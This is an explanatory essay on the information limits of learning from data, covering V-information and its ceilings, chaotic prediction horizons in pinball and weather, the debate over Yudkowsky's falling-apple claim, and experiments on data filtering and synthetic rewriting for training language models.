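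In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) say this hypothesis was "largely untested" in the original paper, which two of them co-wrote. They trained a separate network on each of five types of text, including Wikipedia, computer code and medical papers, and tested all five networks on seven general tasks. Average accuracy rose with epiplexity (correlation 0.88), but the evidence is weak because there were only five data points and the p-value was 0.05.

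Su and colleagues also built a method, EpiSelect, that chooses training data to increase epiplexity as fast as possible. They compared it with ordinary sampling and with ADO, an existing method that favours data on which the loss is falling quickly. Average accuracy on ten tasks was:

| Network size | Ordinary sampling | ADO | EpiSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 38.7% | 39.4% | 39.5% |
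| 1.3 billion parameters | 42.2% | 42.8% | 43.3% |

For the smaller network, the difference between EpiSelect and ADO is well within the variation between training runs. For the larger network, it is half a percentage point, which is more than that variation but still modest.

*PRECOCIAL* (2026) tested more cases, using the loss-curve method to estimate the epiplexity of data from 26 programs that generate artificial training material. Networks that started on data with higher epiplexity generally predicted Wikipedia text better after further training (epiplexity had a rank correlation of −0.64 with perplexity, and lower perplexity is better). The data's time-bounded entropy was almost unrelated to the results. But epiplexity was a poor guide for choosing between similar programs. In two of three automated searches for better programs, a program from an earlier round had higher epiplexity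 than the final one, although the final one gave better results.

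## Does a more capable reader always get more from the same data?

With rule 54, epiplexity fell once the networks had enough computing power to use a shorter program, even though they described the data better than before. Under the standard definition, V-information can also fall when the reader becomes more capable, but one extra condition prevents this. The same condition sets an upper limit on V-information that depends on the data and that more computing power cannot raise.

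### A better reader with a lower score

Let U be a family that contains every rule in V and some more. Xu and colleagues prove that neither V-entropy can rise when the reader moves from V to U:

H_U(Y) ≤ H_V(Y) and H_U(Y|X) ≤ H_V(Y|X).

Adding rules to a family can't raise its lowest average loss. But Xu and colleagues don't prove a similar result for V-information, which is the V-entropy without the data minus the V-entropy with them. If adding rules lowers the loss without the data by more than the loss with them, V-information falls.

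For example, let Y be a fair bit and let X be an exact copy of it. Suppose a reader can only give one answer a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, like a pundit who is "90% sure" about everything. The family contains every rule of this kind, including those that ignore X, so it satisfies optional ignorance. Without X, the pundit backs one of the answers and is right half the time:

H_V(Y) = ½ log₂(1/0.9) + ½ log₂(1/0.1) = 1.74 bits.

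With X, the pundit always gives the right answer a probability of 0.9:

H_V(Y|X) = log₂(1/0.9) = 0.15 bits.

The V-information is 1.58 bits (we round after subtracting), which is more than the entropy of Y. An unlimited reader gains only 1 bit.

| Rules the reader can use | Loss without X | Loss with X | V-information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 90% and 10% | 1.74 | 0.15 | 1.58 |
| The same, plus "always fifty-fifty" | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
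| All rules | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

The middle row adds a single rule that doesn't even use X, and V-information drops by almost half.

The pundit predicts worse than the unlimited reader both before and after seeing X, and gains more only because the starting loss was so high. A pundit who could only say 99% or 1% would gain 3.31 bits from one coin toss, and the gain grows without limit as the forced confidence approaches certainty. If the pundit can only say 100% or 0%, losses can be infinite, and *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026), a paper on causal learning, warns that this can leave V-information undefined.

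Zhang and colleagues write that usable information is less than mutual information because the model families we work with are limited. This claim needs a further condition, since the pundit's family is extremely limited and is still a counterexample.

### The condition that keeps the score from falling

As with the regression on heights, the result depends on whether V contains a rule that outputs the true base rates of the answers, p(y), when its input is blank. If it does, V-information can't fall as V grows and can't exceed the mutual information.

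To prove this, we start with the loss without the data. No rule can beat the true odds on average, so this loss is never below H(Y). V reaches H(Y) because it contains the true base rates, and U reaches it because it contains everything in V. The two families therefore start level, and only the losses with the data differ:

I_U(X→Y) − I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|X) − H_U(Y|X) ≥ 0.

For the ceiling, recall that H(Y|X) is the lowest loss over all functions of X, so H_V(Y|X) can't be below it. Hence

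I_V(X→Y) = H(Y) − H_V(Y|X) ≤ H(Y) − H(Y|X) = I(X;Y).

The result still holds approximately if the family can only come close to the base rates. If its best loss without the data is H(Y) + d, then V-information can exceed mutual information by at most d, and enlarging the family can lower V-information by at most d. For the pundit, d is 0.74 bits.

Pimentel and Cotterell note that the true distribution may lie outside the family. This is rarely a problem when the answer is one of a few labels, because almost any trainable classifier can learn how common each label is. It is more of a problem when Y is open-ended, such as the next paragraph of a document. Nobody knows the true odds of every possible paragraph, so a better language model usually predicts better both with and without the preceding text. The difference between the two could therefore grow or shrink.

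The theorem is also about the best rule available to a reader, and readers don't always use that rule. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* describes two systems that share a family containing the correct rule, so both have 1 bit of V-information about a fair binary outcome. One classifies every case correctly and the other gets half of them wrong. A more capable reader can get at least as much from the data, but may still end up with a bad rule, as the language models did when they overfitted their training sentences.

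### Facts that never reached the data

If X and Y are independent, the ceiling is zero, but background knowledge can raise it, as the key did in the exclusive-or example. We can conclude that X will never help anyone predict Y only if X and Y are independent given any background knowledge a reader could obtain.

This has to be checked for smaller K as well as the largest. A reader who has the key learns the whole message from the ciphertext, but learns nothing from it if they also have a copy of the message. A one-time-pad ciphertext passes the test if both copies of the pad have burned and nobody can find out about the message in another way. We can seldom be so sure about ordinary data, because we can't list everything other people know or might find out.

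Noise reduces the most that any reader can learn from the data, though not necessarily to zero. Suppose we want to know whether a parcel has become one gram heavier, we start out thinking it equally likely that it has or hasn't, and our scale has random errors of about 100 grams. If the errors follow a bell curve, one reading contains about 0.00002 bits of information about the answer, and a cleverer analysis of that reading can't extract more. Averaging ten thousand readings would reduce the error to about a gram if the errors were independent, but the extra readings are new data. If the scale also drifts by a few grams during the weighing, averaging won't remove the drift.

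### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Chaos turns small amounts of noise into large errors. In a chaotic system, two nearly identical starting states move apart exponentially. If the distance between them grows like e^(λt), the time until a forecast's error exceeds what we can tolerate is

t ≈ (1/λ) × ln(tolerance / initial error).

The growth rate λ is the Lyapunov exponent, and 1/λ is the Lyapunov time, the time an error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7.

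Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works through an example. A ball moves without friction among three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm and at least L = 5 cm from the next. Suppose we are wrong about the ball's path by a small sideways distance db. It then hits the curved disk at a slightly different place, where the surface has a slightly different angle. If that angle differs by dθ, the ball's new direction differs by 2dθ, because the angle of reflection changes along with the angle of incidence. Since db = R cos θ dθ, the error by the time the ball reaches the next disk is at least

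2L dθ = 2L db / (R cos θ) ≥ (2L/R) db = 5 db.

Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five. An error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ m, grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, and we can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. The formula gives the following horizons for a tolerance of 2 cm:

| Initial error | Bounces we can predict |
|---|---|
| 1 mm | 1.9 |
| 0.1 mm | 3.3 |
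| 0.001 mm | 6.2 |
| Diameter of an atom | 11.9 |

A measurement to within 0.1 mm reduces an uncertainty of 2 cm by a factor of 200, which is 7.6 bits, and each bounce uses up 2.3 bits. Someone who knows geometry can predict about three bounces from this measurement, while someone who doesn't can't predict even the first. A superintelligence can also predict only about three, because the data don't contain the further digits needed to predict more.

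A capable reader may reduce the initial error a little by combining observations, such as the frames of a film of the ball's approach. But the film also has limited precision, and the number of predictable bounces grows only with the logarithm of precision, so a tenfold improvement adds just 1.4 bounces. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) concludes more generally that chaotic systems offer diminishing returns to intelligence, even if their laws are deterministic and perfectly known.

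Weather may have a stricter limit. The pinball formula lets us predict as far ahead as we like if we can make the initial error small enough. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains why the meteorologist Edward Lorenz thought this would fail for the atmosphere. Errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in clouds, which grow faster than errors in storm systems, and errors at small scales spread to larger ones. Suppose a weather model gives useful forecasts for seven days, and errors grow twice as fast each time we halve the size of the smallest features it includes. The first halving then adds 3.5 days and the next adds 1.75, so even infinitely many halvings would bring the total to only 14 days. Palmer adds that nobody has proved that the equations of fluid motion impose such a limit.

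Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, cite an estimate that the spread of small-scale errors becomes the main limit on forecasts only when initial errors are about a tenth of their present size. Until then, better observations should keep improving forecasts.

In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) took GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, and used the weather that actually followed to adjust the starting conditions for 732 forecasts from 2020. This cut the average error at ten days by 86%. When they optimised 61 of the forecasts at higher numerical precision, some skill remained at 33 days. That seems to contradict the two-week limit, but they found the starting conditions only after the weather had happened. Similarly, a film of all 12 bounces would let us work out,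 after the game, where the pinball started to within an atom's width. Vonich and Hakim leave open whether anyone could find such starting conditions in time for a real forecast.

Their result may also reflect GraphCast more than the atmosphere. When they gave the adjusted starting conditions to a second model, Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at 21%, on day four. Selz and Craig tested several machine-learning weather models, including a version of GraphCast, and none reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed no sign of a limit to predictability.

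We also shouldn't assume that today's readers have reached the ceiling. Gilpin (2023) compared 24 forecasting methods on 135 chaotic systems with few variables. Large general-purpose models did best, although they had no built-in knowledge of dynamics. Some of their predictions stayed accurate for up to two dozen Lyapunov times. Errors grow by a factor of about 26 billion in that time, so by the formula such a forecast needs a starting state correct to ten or eleven digits. Observations of nature are seldom that precise, although simulations can be.

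*How chaotic is chaos?*, a post on the blog Stochastic Lifestyle, treats claims of accurate forecasts beyond a single Lyapunov time as dubious, even for a network with an error of one in a million. That seems too strict. At the average growth rate, an initial error of one in a million takes about 11.5 Lyapunov times to reach 10%. A network that adds a new error at every step will reach 10% sooner, but not necessarily much sooner.

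The limit also depends on the question. We may be unable to predict whether it will rain on a given day next year but still know how often it rains in that month. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable, but that in some systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably. They think chaos in the brain probably makes some aspects of human behaviour inherently unpredictable, but they don't claim to have shown it. If they are right, no reader could answer every question about a person's future, even with a complete record of that person's past.

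People can also get good results without long forecasts. Heninger observes that professional pinball players keep the ball away from the chaotic parts of the table by catching it with the flippers and aiming for ramps where its path is predictable. A LessWrong commenter on *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* objects that the 12-bounce limit therefore doesn't establish a limit on skill at the game. This is right, because the calculation is about a ball that nobody touches after launch. The research group AI Impacts likewise notes that people might be controllable even if they are unpredictable, provided that someone can intervene faster than errors grow. Such control requires new observations along the way, so it doesn't increase what a reader can learn from a fixed dataset.

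### A reader who already knows the answer

Data can also be uninformative because the reader already knows what they would reveal. Suppose the enemy gives each of the eight harbours a code name, chosen at random for each operation, and we intercept the message "Attack Heron". Three people in our headquarters read it. A new clerk has no codebook, an analyst has a stolen copy, and the head of intelligence has both the codebook and a reliable agent's report that names the target harbour.

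| Reader | Uncertainty before | Uncertainty after | Gain from the intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0 |
| Analyst | 3 bits | 0 | 3 bits |
| Head of intelligence | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each reader knows everything the one above knows, and something more. The value of the intercept first rises with background knowledge, because the reader needs the codebook to understand it, and then falls, because the reader already knows the target. If the agent had only narrowed the target to two harbours, the intercept would have given the head of intelligence 1 bit.

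In general, nobody can learn more about a question than they don't yet know:

I(X;Y|K) ≤ H(Y|K).

More computing power can have the same effect as the agent's report. Suppose we already hold an encrypted copy of the order and now receive the same order in plain text. Readers who can't break the cipher gain 3 bits from the plain text, while those who can gain nothing because they already knew the harbour. In Hewitt and colleagues' notation, K is the encrypted copy and the gain is I_V(X→Y|K), which drops from 3 bits to 0 as the family grows.

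This is consistent with the theorem about base rates, which covers what a reader gets from X when it starts with nothing else. The theorem extends to readers with background knowledge only if V contains the true odds of Y given K, and a family that can't decipher K doesn't contain them. With both documents, the stronger reader still never does worse than the weaker one, but it gets less of its total from the new document.

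A more capable reader won't necessarily learn more from the same dataset. The amount learned may start at zero, rise as the reader learns how to interpret the data, and fall back to zero once the reader can get the same answer without the data.

### Flickering stars and a falling apple

In his short story *That Alien Message* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that we are very far below any limit on what can be learned from data. The story is set in a world where the average IQ is 140 and people as gifted as Einstein are common. One night, stars across the galaxy begin to brighten or dim by a factor of exactly 256, one star per second, timed so that the changes appear regular only from Earth. After about six weeks the changes stop, and humanity has a message of 4,194,304 bits.

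The analysts soon notice that the message is highly repetitive. Its bits fall into groups of 32, each group resembles its neighbours, and the pattern approximately repeats after 512 groups. They conclude that it is a grid of 512 by 256 cells. After years of work, the two main remaining theories are that the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space and that it encodes a cellular automaton. To avoid fitting theories to chance patterns, the analysts show new students only the first 32 rows and check whether the students' theories predict the other 224.

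Ten years later, a second grid arrives. Its first 128 bits rule out the leading automaton theories and show that the objects in the five-dimensional space are moving. A third grid shows how their motion changes and requires a major revision of the physics. The fourth adds little, and the fifth and later grids look almost exactly as expected. Much later, the humans have learned enough to outwit the senders, whose world runs far more slowly than ours.

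Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his observations very inefficiently. He claims that an ideal reasoner, a "Bayesian superintelligence", watching an apple fall through a webcam would have thought of general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics". It might even guess the theory from the first frame, if the picture showed how a blade of grass bends under its own weight.

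Yudkowsky accepts that there are limits on what can be learned from data, and he lists three: one more bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, a redundant message contains no more information than its compressed version, and a bit with no correlation to a quantity gives no information about it. These agree with the ceilings above. He objects when people hear that something has a limit and assume the limit must be close to what they are used to. He thinks the right comparison is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that no real computer could carry out. It considers every computable hypothesis, gives simpler ones more weight, and updates on all the data.

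Three uncompressed frames from the webcam, at 640 by 480 pixels and 24 bits per pixel, contain about 22 million bits. The equations of general relativity would take only a few thousand bits in a suitable notation. But the 22 million bits mostly describe the colours of an apple and a wall, and only those that bear on the choice between theories of gravity count.

In Heninger's pinball example, by contrast, we can calculate the limit on predicting where the ball goes, and it is only a few bounces beyond what an ordinary physicist with a good camera could predict. So a limit isn't always far away, and we can't tell whether it is without looking at the particular question and data.

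### Thinking of a theory and having evidence for it

In a 2023 reply, a computational physicist who writes as titotal agreed that an ideal reasoner could learn a lot from a few frames in the apple example. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the parts near its centre move further across the picture than the parts near its edge, which suggests a solid, three-dimensional object. A third frame shows that the apple is speeding up. After that the gains shrink quickly, and frame 21 contains almost nothing that the first 20 didn't.

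The first difficulty is that many theories fit the frames equally well. The ground might exert the same downward pull on everything, objects might accelerate by nature, or the camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship. To explain the fall by the attraction of masses, the reasoner has to suppose that an object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple is just out of view. The frames also wouldn't show whether that object's pull weakens with the square of the distance, the cube, or not at all, because the apple's distance from the Earth's centre hardly changes.

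A second apple would make matters worse, because two apples falling side by side don't visibly move towards each other, which looks like evidence against the idea that masses attract. They do attract each other, but the force between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart is only about 3 × 10⁻¹² newtons. In ten seconds it would move each apple just over a nanometre. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller because of an arithmetic slip, which doesn't affect the argument.) In a picture a metre wide and a thousand pixels across, that movement is about a millionth of a pixel. By titotal's estimate, a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with 0.02 newtons, seven billion times the force between the two apples.

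Averaging over a huge number of videos wouldn't necessarily help, because two apples side by side also change the flow of air around them, perhaps in a way that draws them together. Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s by designing an experiment with a 160 kg ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

General relativity is even harder to detect in the frames. Near the Earth's surface, its predictions for a falling apple differ from Newton's by less than one part in a billion. At 30 frames per second, three frames cover a fifteenth of a second, in which an apple released from rest falls about 2 cm. Over that distance, the two theories disagree about the apple's position by roughly a tenth of the width of an atom. A reasoner who has to estimate the strength of gravity from the same frames can't use even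 this difference, because a tiny change in the estimate would cancel it.

We can express this with Bayes' theorem. The odds between two theories after seeing the evidence E are

P(GR|E) / P(N|E) = [P(GR) / P(N)] × [P(E|GR) / P(E|N)],

where GR is general relativity and N is Newton's theory. If both theories give the frames practically the same probability, the last factor is 1 and the odds stay where they were. The reasoner can think of general relativity as early as it likes, and the frames still won't favour it. Its preference will come from its prior probabilities. Solomonoff induction gives more weight to theories with shorter descriptions, which favours Newton's law over Einstein's, and favours a constant downward acceleration over both.

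titotal finally reveals that the apple and the grass in the example pictures are computer graphics, made with software that contains neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's. Since a world without either law can produce such pictures, the pictures can't prove that either law is true.

How much of this refutes Yudkowsky depends on what he meant. titotal attacks the untenable claim that a superintelligence would give Newtonian gravity a high probability after three frames and general relativity a fairly high one after a single frame with grass. But Yudkowsky wrote only that general relativity would be under consideration, and titotal concedes that he might have meant only that the superintelligence would invent the equations. That weaker claim is plausible for a reasoner with enormous computing power. Einstein himself started from one of titotal's rival explanations, that a person in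 a closed room can't tell gravity from the room's acceleration.

titotal regards the weaker claim as uninteresting, on the grounds that a monkey at a typewriter could also write down the equations. That undervalues hypotheses. A theory that the evidence doesn't yet favour can still tell a reader which measurement would settle the matter, and can make old or new data informative when they would otherwise have seemed unremarkable, as Einstein's theory did for the orbit of Mercury. In Yudkowsky's story, years of thought about the first grid left two theories standing. The second grid needed only 128 bits to decide between them, because people had already worked out what each theory predicted.

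## Do larger language models get more out of the same text?

We can use language models to test directly whether a more capable reader gets more from the same data. Researchers train models of different sizes on the same text, then measure each model's average log-loss on text it hasn't seen. If every model starts from random weights, none has background knowledge, so the models differ only in size and in the amount of computation used to train them.

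*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) tests this with text that AI developers normally throw away. Much of the text used to train language models comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but developers first filter out most of the archive as junk. A filter is a computation on the data, so it can't help a reader with unlimited computing power, who could apply it anyway. Mohri and colleagues wanted to know whether real models can become so large that filtering stops helping them too.

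### Web pages that only larger models can use

They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, roughly as much text as 5,000 novels, and made five smaller versions of it with standard filters that sort pages by quality rather than remove dangerous topics.

| Filter | Pages it keeps | Share of the text kept |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Those with at least two common English words, such as "the" and "of" | 50.4% |
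| Repetition | Those without too many duplicate lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
| English | Those that a classifier recognises as English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | Those that pass the three filters above and several similar ones | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages that aren't duplicates and that a classifier rates highly | 2.1% |

They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on the full sample and on each filtered version, varying the number of passes through the text. They averaged each model's loss over three collections of cleaner English text: ordinary web pages, educational web pages and machine-written material.

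The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better when trained on text from any of the four looser filters than on the full sample. This was true even after 100 billion tokens of training on the full sample, or about 150 passes, and more training seemed unlikely to change it. Models with at least 330 million parameters did better with the full sample than with any of the five filtered versions after enough training, and this happened sooner for larger models. The largest model trained on the full sample had the lowest loss, 3.37 nats per token. So the larger models got better at predicting clean English by also training on the 72% of the text that the English filter had rejected.

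The strictest filter left only 14 million tokens, which is very little for a model with a billion parameters. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated that comparison with 100 million tokens of equally well-filtered text, and training on the full sample still gave better results.

V-information can't be negative, because a reader can always ignore the data, but a model in training doesn't have that option. Training penalises it for every token it predicts badly, including junk, so a small model uses up capacity on junk that it needs for other text. Mohri and colleagues illustrate this with a simple linear model that has room for r patterns. If the patterns in the data have strengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, the lowest error it can reach, beyond unavoidable noise, is

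(σᵣ₊₁)² + (σᵣ₊₂)² + …,

which is the total for the patterns that don't fit. Suppose ordinary prose has a strength of 2 and junk has a strength of 3. A model with room for one pattern learns the junk, because that removes 9 units of error instead of 4, and it never learns the prose. Filtering out the junk would fix this. A model with room for both patterns learns both, and the junk does no harm.

This explains why larger models tolerate junk, but not why they benefit from it. For that, the rejected pages must contain something useful.

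### What is left when the words are shuffled

Mohri and colleagues added artificial junk to the sample to test how bad text can be and still help. In one experiment, they made up 10,000 "words" of three to eight random letters and strung them together at random. These strings hurt the smallest model, but the harm shrank as the models grew. Adding a small amount, 20% of the sample, even lowered the loss. The strings may have helped by discouraging the models from memorising the sample, or because they look a little like real text, with words of ordinary length separated by spaces.

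In another experiment, they added other Common Crawl pages with the words on each page shuffled. This also hurt the smallest model, whatever the amount. But at 330 million parameters, the models trained with shuffled pages overtook the model trained without them after about 11 billion training tokens. The only exception was the model trained on eight times as much shuffled text as ordinary text, which was still improving when training stopped.

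Shuffling the words on a page destroys grammar and much of the meaning, but it preserves how often each word occurs and which words occur together. A shuffled version of "The capital of France is Paris" still has "France" and "Paris" close to each other. A model can learn from many such pages that a text about France is more likely to mention Paris, which also helps it predict ordinary sentences. But it has to distinguish the shuffled pages from ordinary ones, where word order matters, and a small model may not have the capacity to learn both.

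This experiment shows that adding the same poor text can make a small model worse and a larger one better. The advantage disappeared for the first token of a document, when there is no earlier text to indicate whether the rest will be in order. Because the shuffled pages were additional text, the experiment doesn't show that larger models get more from a fixed sample.

Making a model larger does not protect it against false text. Mohri and colleagues expect a model to learn that the capital of France is Copenhagen if that claim appears often enough in its training data. They searched Common Crawl for pages related to exam questions in four subjects and had GPT-5-mini judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. Supporting pages outnumbered contradictory ones by more than ten to one, although most pages did neither. Filtering could matter more for a subject on which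 most pages are wrong.

### Would this work for the whole of Common Crawl?

Earlier work pointed in this direction. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that training a model on the same text up to about four times works almost as well as training it on fresh text, but that further repetition helps less. In 2024 Sachin Goyal and colleagues argued, from experiments on models that combine images and text, that developers with more computing power should filter their data less. Neither group showed that a language model could do best with no filter.

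Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison between unfiltered text and RefinedWeb with samples of up to 10 billion tokens and models of up to 7 billion parameters. With larger samples, it took more passes through the data before unfiltered text produced a better model than RefinedWeb. For a model with 1 billion parameters, it took about one pass through 670 million tokens, three through 2 billion and ten through 10 billion. A model with 80 million parameters did better when trained on unfiltered text with the smallest sample, but not with the largest.

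They extrapolated from these crossing points to a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl, and estimated that unfiltered text would start to outperform filtered text at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations (FLOP). They estimated that the largest training runs use about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, one two-thousandth of that, and cited a forecast that training runs will reach 10²⁹ by 2030.

They made the estimate once by assuming 600 training tokens for each parameter and once by assuming four passes through the text. The results agree closely, but this is less reassuring than it seems because the two assumptions imply very different training runs, both far beyond anything in the experiments. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so with 600 tokens per parameter, 10³⁰ operations would train a model with 17 trillion parameters in about 42 passes. With four passes, the same number of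 operations would train a model ten times as large.

The extrapolation also covers a 24,000-fold increase in the amount of text. The points on the final graph lie almost exactly on a straight line, but they come from curves Mohri and colleagues had already fitted to their results, and some of the crossings behind those curves are extrapolations too. After a hundred or so passes, loss can start to rise again, so a predicted crossing may never happen. The estimate also applies only to RefinedWeb, and a better filter might stay useful for longer. The figure of 10³⁰ is a rough guess.

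### Larger models can also waste text

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how much a model can learn from only 200 million tokens with unlimited computing power. With the usual training method, too many passes over the text or too many parameters raised the loss on new text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The models were overfitting, as in the earlier experiments with labelled sentence pairs.

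The remedy was much stronger weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks all of a model's weights slightly at every training step. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. With this change, the loss fell steadily as the models grew, and closely followed

loss = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02,

where N is the number of parameters in billions. The formula puts a model with 1.4 billion parameters within 0.04 nats of the limit, so a larger one would hardly do better.

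But 3.43 was the lowest loss that method could reach, and another method got more out of the same text. Kim and colleagues trained several models separately on the same 200 million tokens, each with its own random starting weights and text order, and averaged their predictions. They express the gains as data efficiency, which is how many times as much text the usual method would need to reach the same loss.

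| Method | Estimated lowest loss | Data efficiency at that limit | Data efficiency of the best model trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 3.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Stronger weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 | 2.09 |
| Stronger weight decay and averaging | 3.17 | 5.17 | 3.75 |

The limits are extrapolated to ever larger models and, in the last row, to ever more of them. The last column needs no extrapolation, and its figure of 3.75 comes from averaging five models with 1.4 billion parameters each.

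Kim and colleagues then generated new text from an average of eight models with 300 million parameters each, and trained a single 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of this and the original text. The single model kept 83% of the benefit of averaging and reached a loss of 3.36, below the limit for a directly trained model of any size. So 300 million parameters were enough to hold most of what the eight models had learned, but direct training didn't find it. The theorem about base rates covers only the best rule available to a reader, and this experiment shows how far ordinary training falls short of that rule.

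Mohri and colleagues may have used too little weight decay in their filtering experiments. They tried values up to 0.5, while the best settings in the 200-million-token experiments were between 0.8 and 3.2. The effective difference is smaller, because how much the weights shrink also depends on the learning rate, which Mohri and colleagues set higher. Still, the filtered datasets were the smallest and therefore the easiest to overfit. Stronger weight decay might have helped most with those datasets and postponed the point at which unfiltered text gave better results.

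### Rewriting text before training on it

A reader can also use computing power to think about a text before learning from it. In several recent experiments, one language model rewrites a fixed collection of text or adds explanations to it, and another model trains on the result.

If the rewriting model has learned only from the same collection, the data processing inequality implies that the rewritten text can't contain any new information about the world. It can still help by making existing information easier to use, as the product AB did for the logistic reader. A rewriting model trained on other text can also add background knowledge. Most experiments use such a model, so their results mix the two effects.

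In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) started with 480 million tokens from web pages about mathematics. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini write out the thoughts that might have led an author from each passage to the next. They then trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on the text with these thoughts inserted, and compared it with models trained on other versions of the text. Each model trained on 8 billion tokens, counting repeats.

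| Training text | Competition problems solved (MATH) | School problems solved (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| The 480 million tokens, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| 8 billion tokens of fresh text | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| Paraphrases by GPT-4o-mini | 11.1% | 12.4% |
| Paraphrases with added reasoning | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| Original text with thoughts inserted | 25.4% | 33.6% |

Inserting the thoughts helped more than adding 17 times as much fresh text. But GPT-4o-mini was instructed to supply missing background knowledge, so we can't credit the whole gain to the 480 million tokens. The trained model had also practised writing thoughts before continuing, which helps with exam problems. When it had to reason in ordinary text instead of the special format for thoughts, its MATH score fell to 20.3%.

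Ruan and colleagues also had the small model write its own thoughts. It first learned how from a separate 240 million tokens with thoughts by GPT-4o-mini. It then wrote four candidate thoughts for each passage in a fixed collection of 1.92 billion tokens, and the researchers chose among them at random, giving more weight to candidates that were simple and made the passage easier to predict. A fresh copy of the original model trained on the passages with the chosen thoughts, then wrote the thoughts for the next round. MATH scores rose for three rounds. The researchers added no outside knowledge between rounds, so the improvement from each round to the next must come from computation.

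Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, again studied pre-training on 200 million tokens, using a separate model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, to rewrite the text. With 32 paraphrases of each page, a model with 300 million parameters reached a loss of 3.41 instead of 3.55, a data efficiency of 1.48. Joining all paraphrases of a page into one long document raised the data efficiency to 1.64, and inserting explanations into the original page raised it to 1.80. The joined documents worked best with the original page at the end. Kim and colleagues suspect this is because reconstructing a detailed page from looser paraphrases is harder than the reverse, much as inferring the moves of a chess game from the final position is harder than working out the position from the moves.

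They offer some evidence that the gain doesn't come only from knowledge Llama adds to the text. When they made the learning model five times as large and kept Llama the same, the larger model gained more from the rewritten text. If Llama were only filling gaps in the model's knowledge, we might expect a stronger model to gain less. But both models were trained on only 200 million tokens of ordinary text, and Llama on vastly more, so Llama still had plenty of knowledge to add.

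In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 3 billion parameters on a fixed collection of documents. They found pairs of similar documents in the collection and trained the model to produce one document of a pair from the other. They then used it, without any outside model, to generate many new documents, and trained a new model on these and the originals.

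With 10 billion tokens of original text, the new documents raised average accuracy on six question-answering tests from 47.7% to 50.0%. A model with 20 times as much original text scored 53.2%, so the new documents provided 42% of the benefit of the extra text. With 50 billion tokens, they provided 48% of the benefit of having about ten times as much original text, though the gains from the new documents and from the extra text were both smaller. The new documents helped even though about 15% of those in the smaller experiment contained factual errors, compared with 2% of real documents. But Yang and colleagues used the same training settings throughout, so the model that only repeated its text 20 times might have done better with stronger weight decay.

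In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) also had models rewrite their own training text. They trained each model on 5 billion tokens of educational web pages, then showed it 1,000 sample rewrites by GLM-5.2, a much stronger model. The trained model rewrote all the pages as tutorials, tables, lists of questions and answers, and mathematical explanations. A new model of the same size then trained on a mixture of originals and rewrites. At every size from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, the best model trained on a mixture beat the best one trained only on the originals. The samples from GLM-5.2 totaled only 7 million tokens, so they can't have added much knowledge.

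More computing power also made rewriting more worthwhile. The model with 3 billion parameters did best when rewrites made up 13% of its training text on a budget equal to three passes through the original, and 71% on a budget of 24 passes. Models trained only on repeats of the original text got worse after three passes.

In a separate experiment by Roberts and colleagues, the rewriting model did have other sources. It was SmolLM2-1.7B, which had trained on 11 trillion tokens, including a lot of computer code. When a model with 22 billion parameters trained on a mixture with 32% rewrites, its average loss over 16 types of text was 0.983 bits per byte, compared with 1.061 without rewrites. A third of that improvement came from computer code, where the loss fell from 1.106 to 0.694. The loss did not improve on C4, a collection of ordinary web text. The model apparently learned about code from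 SmolLM2's training data through the rewrites.

### Average loss and particular inferences

We can't tell from a lower average loss which inferences a model has learned to make. Suppose a model learns a fact that matters for one token in a million, and the probability it gives to the right answer there rises from one in a thousand to nearly 1. Its loss on that token falls by 6.9 nats, but its average loss falls by only 0.000007 nats. That change would be invisible next to the improvements in these experiments, which are mostly between 0.01 and 0.5 nats per token. A model could achieve those improvements through better grammar and formatting without learning the fact.

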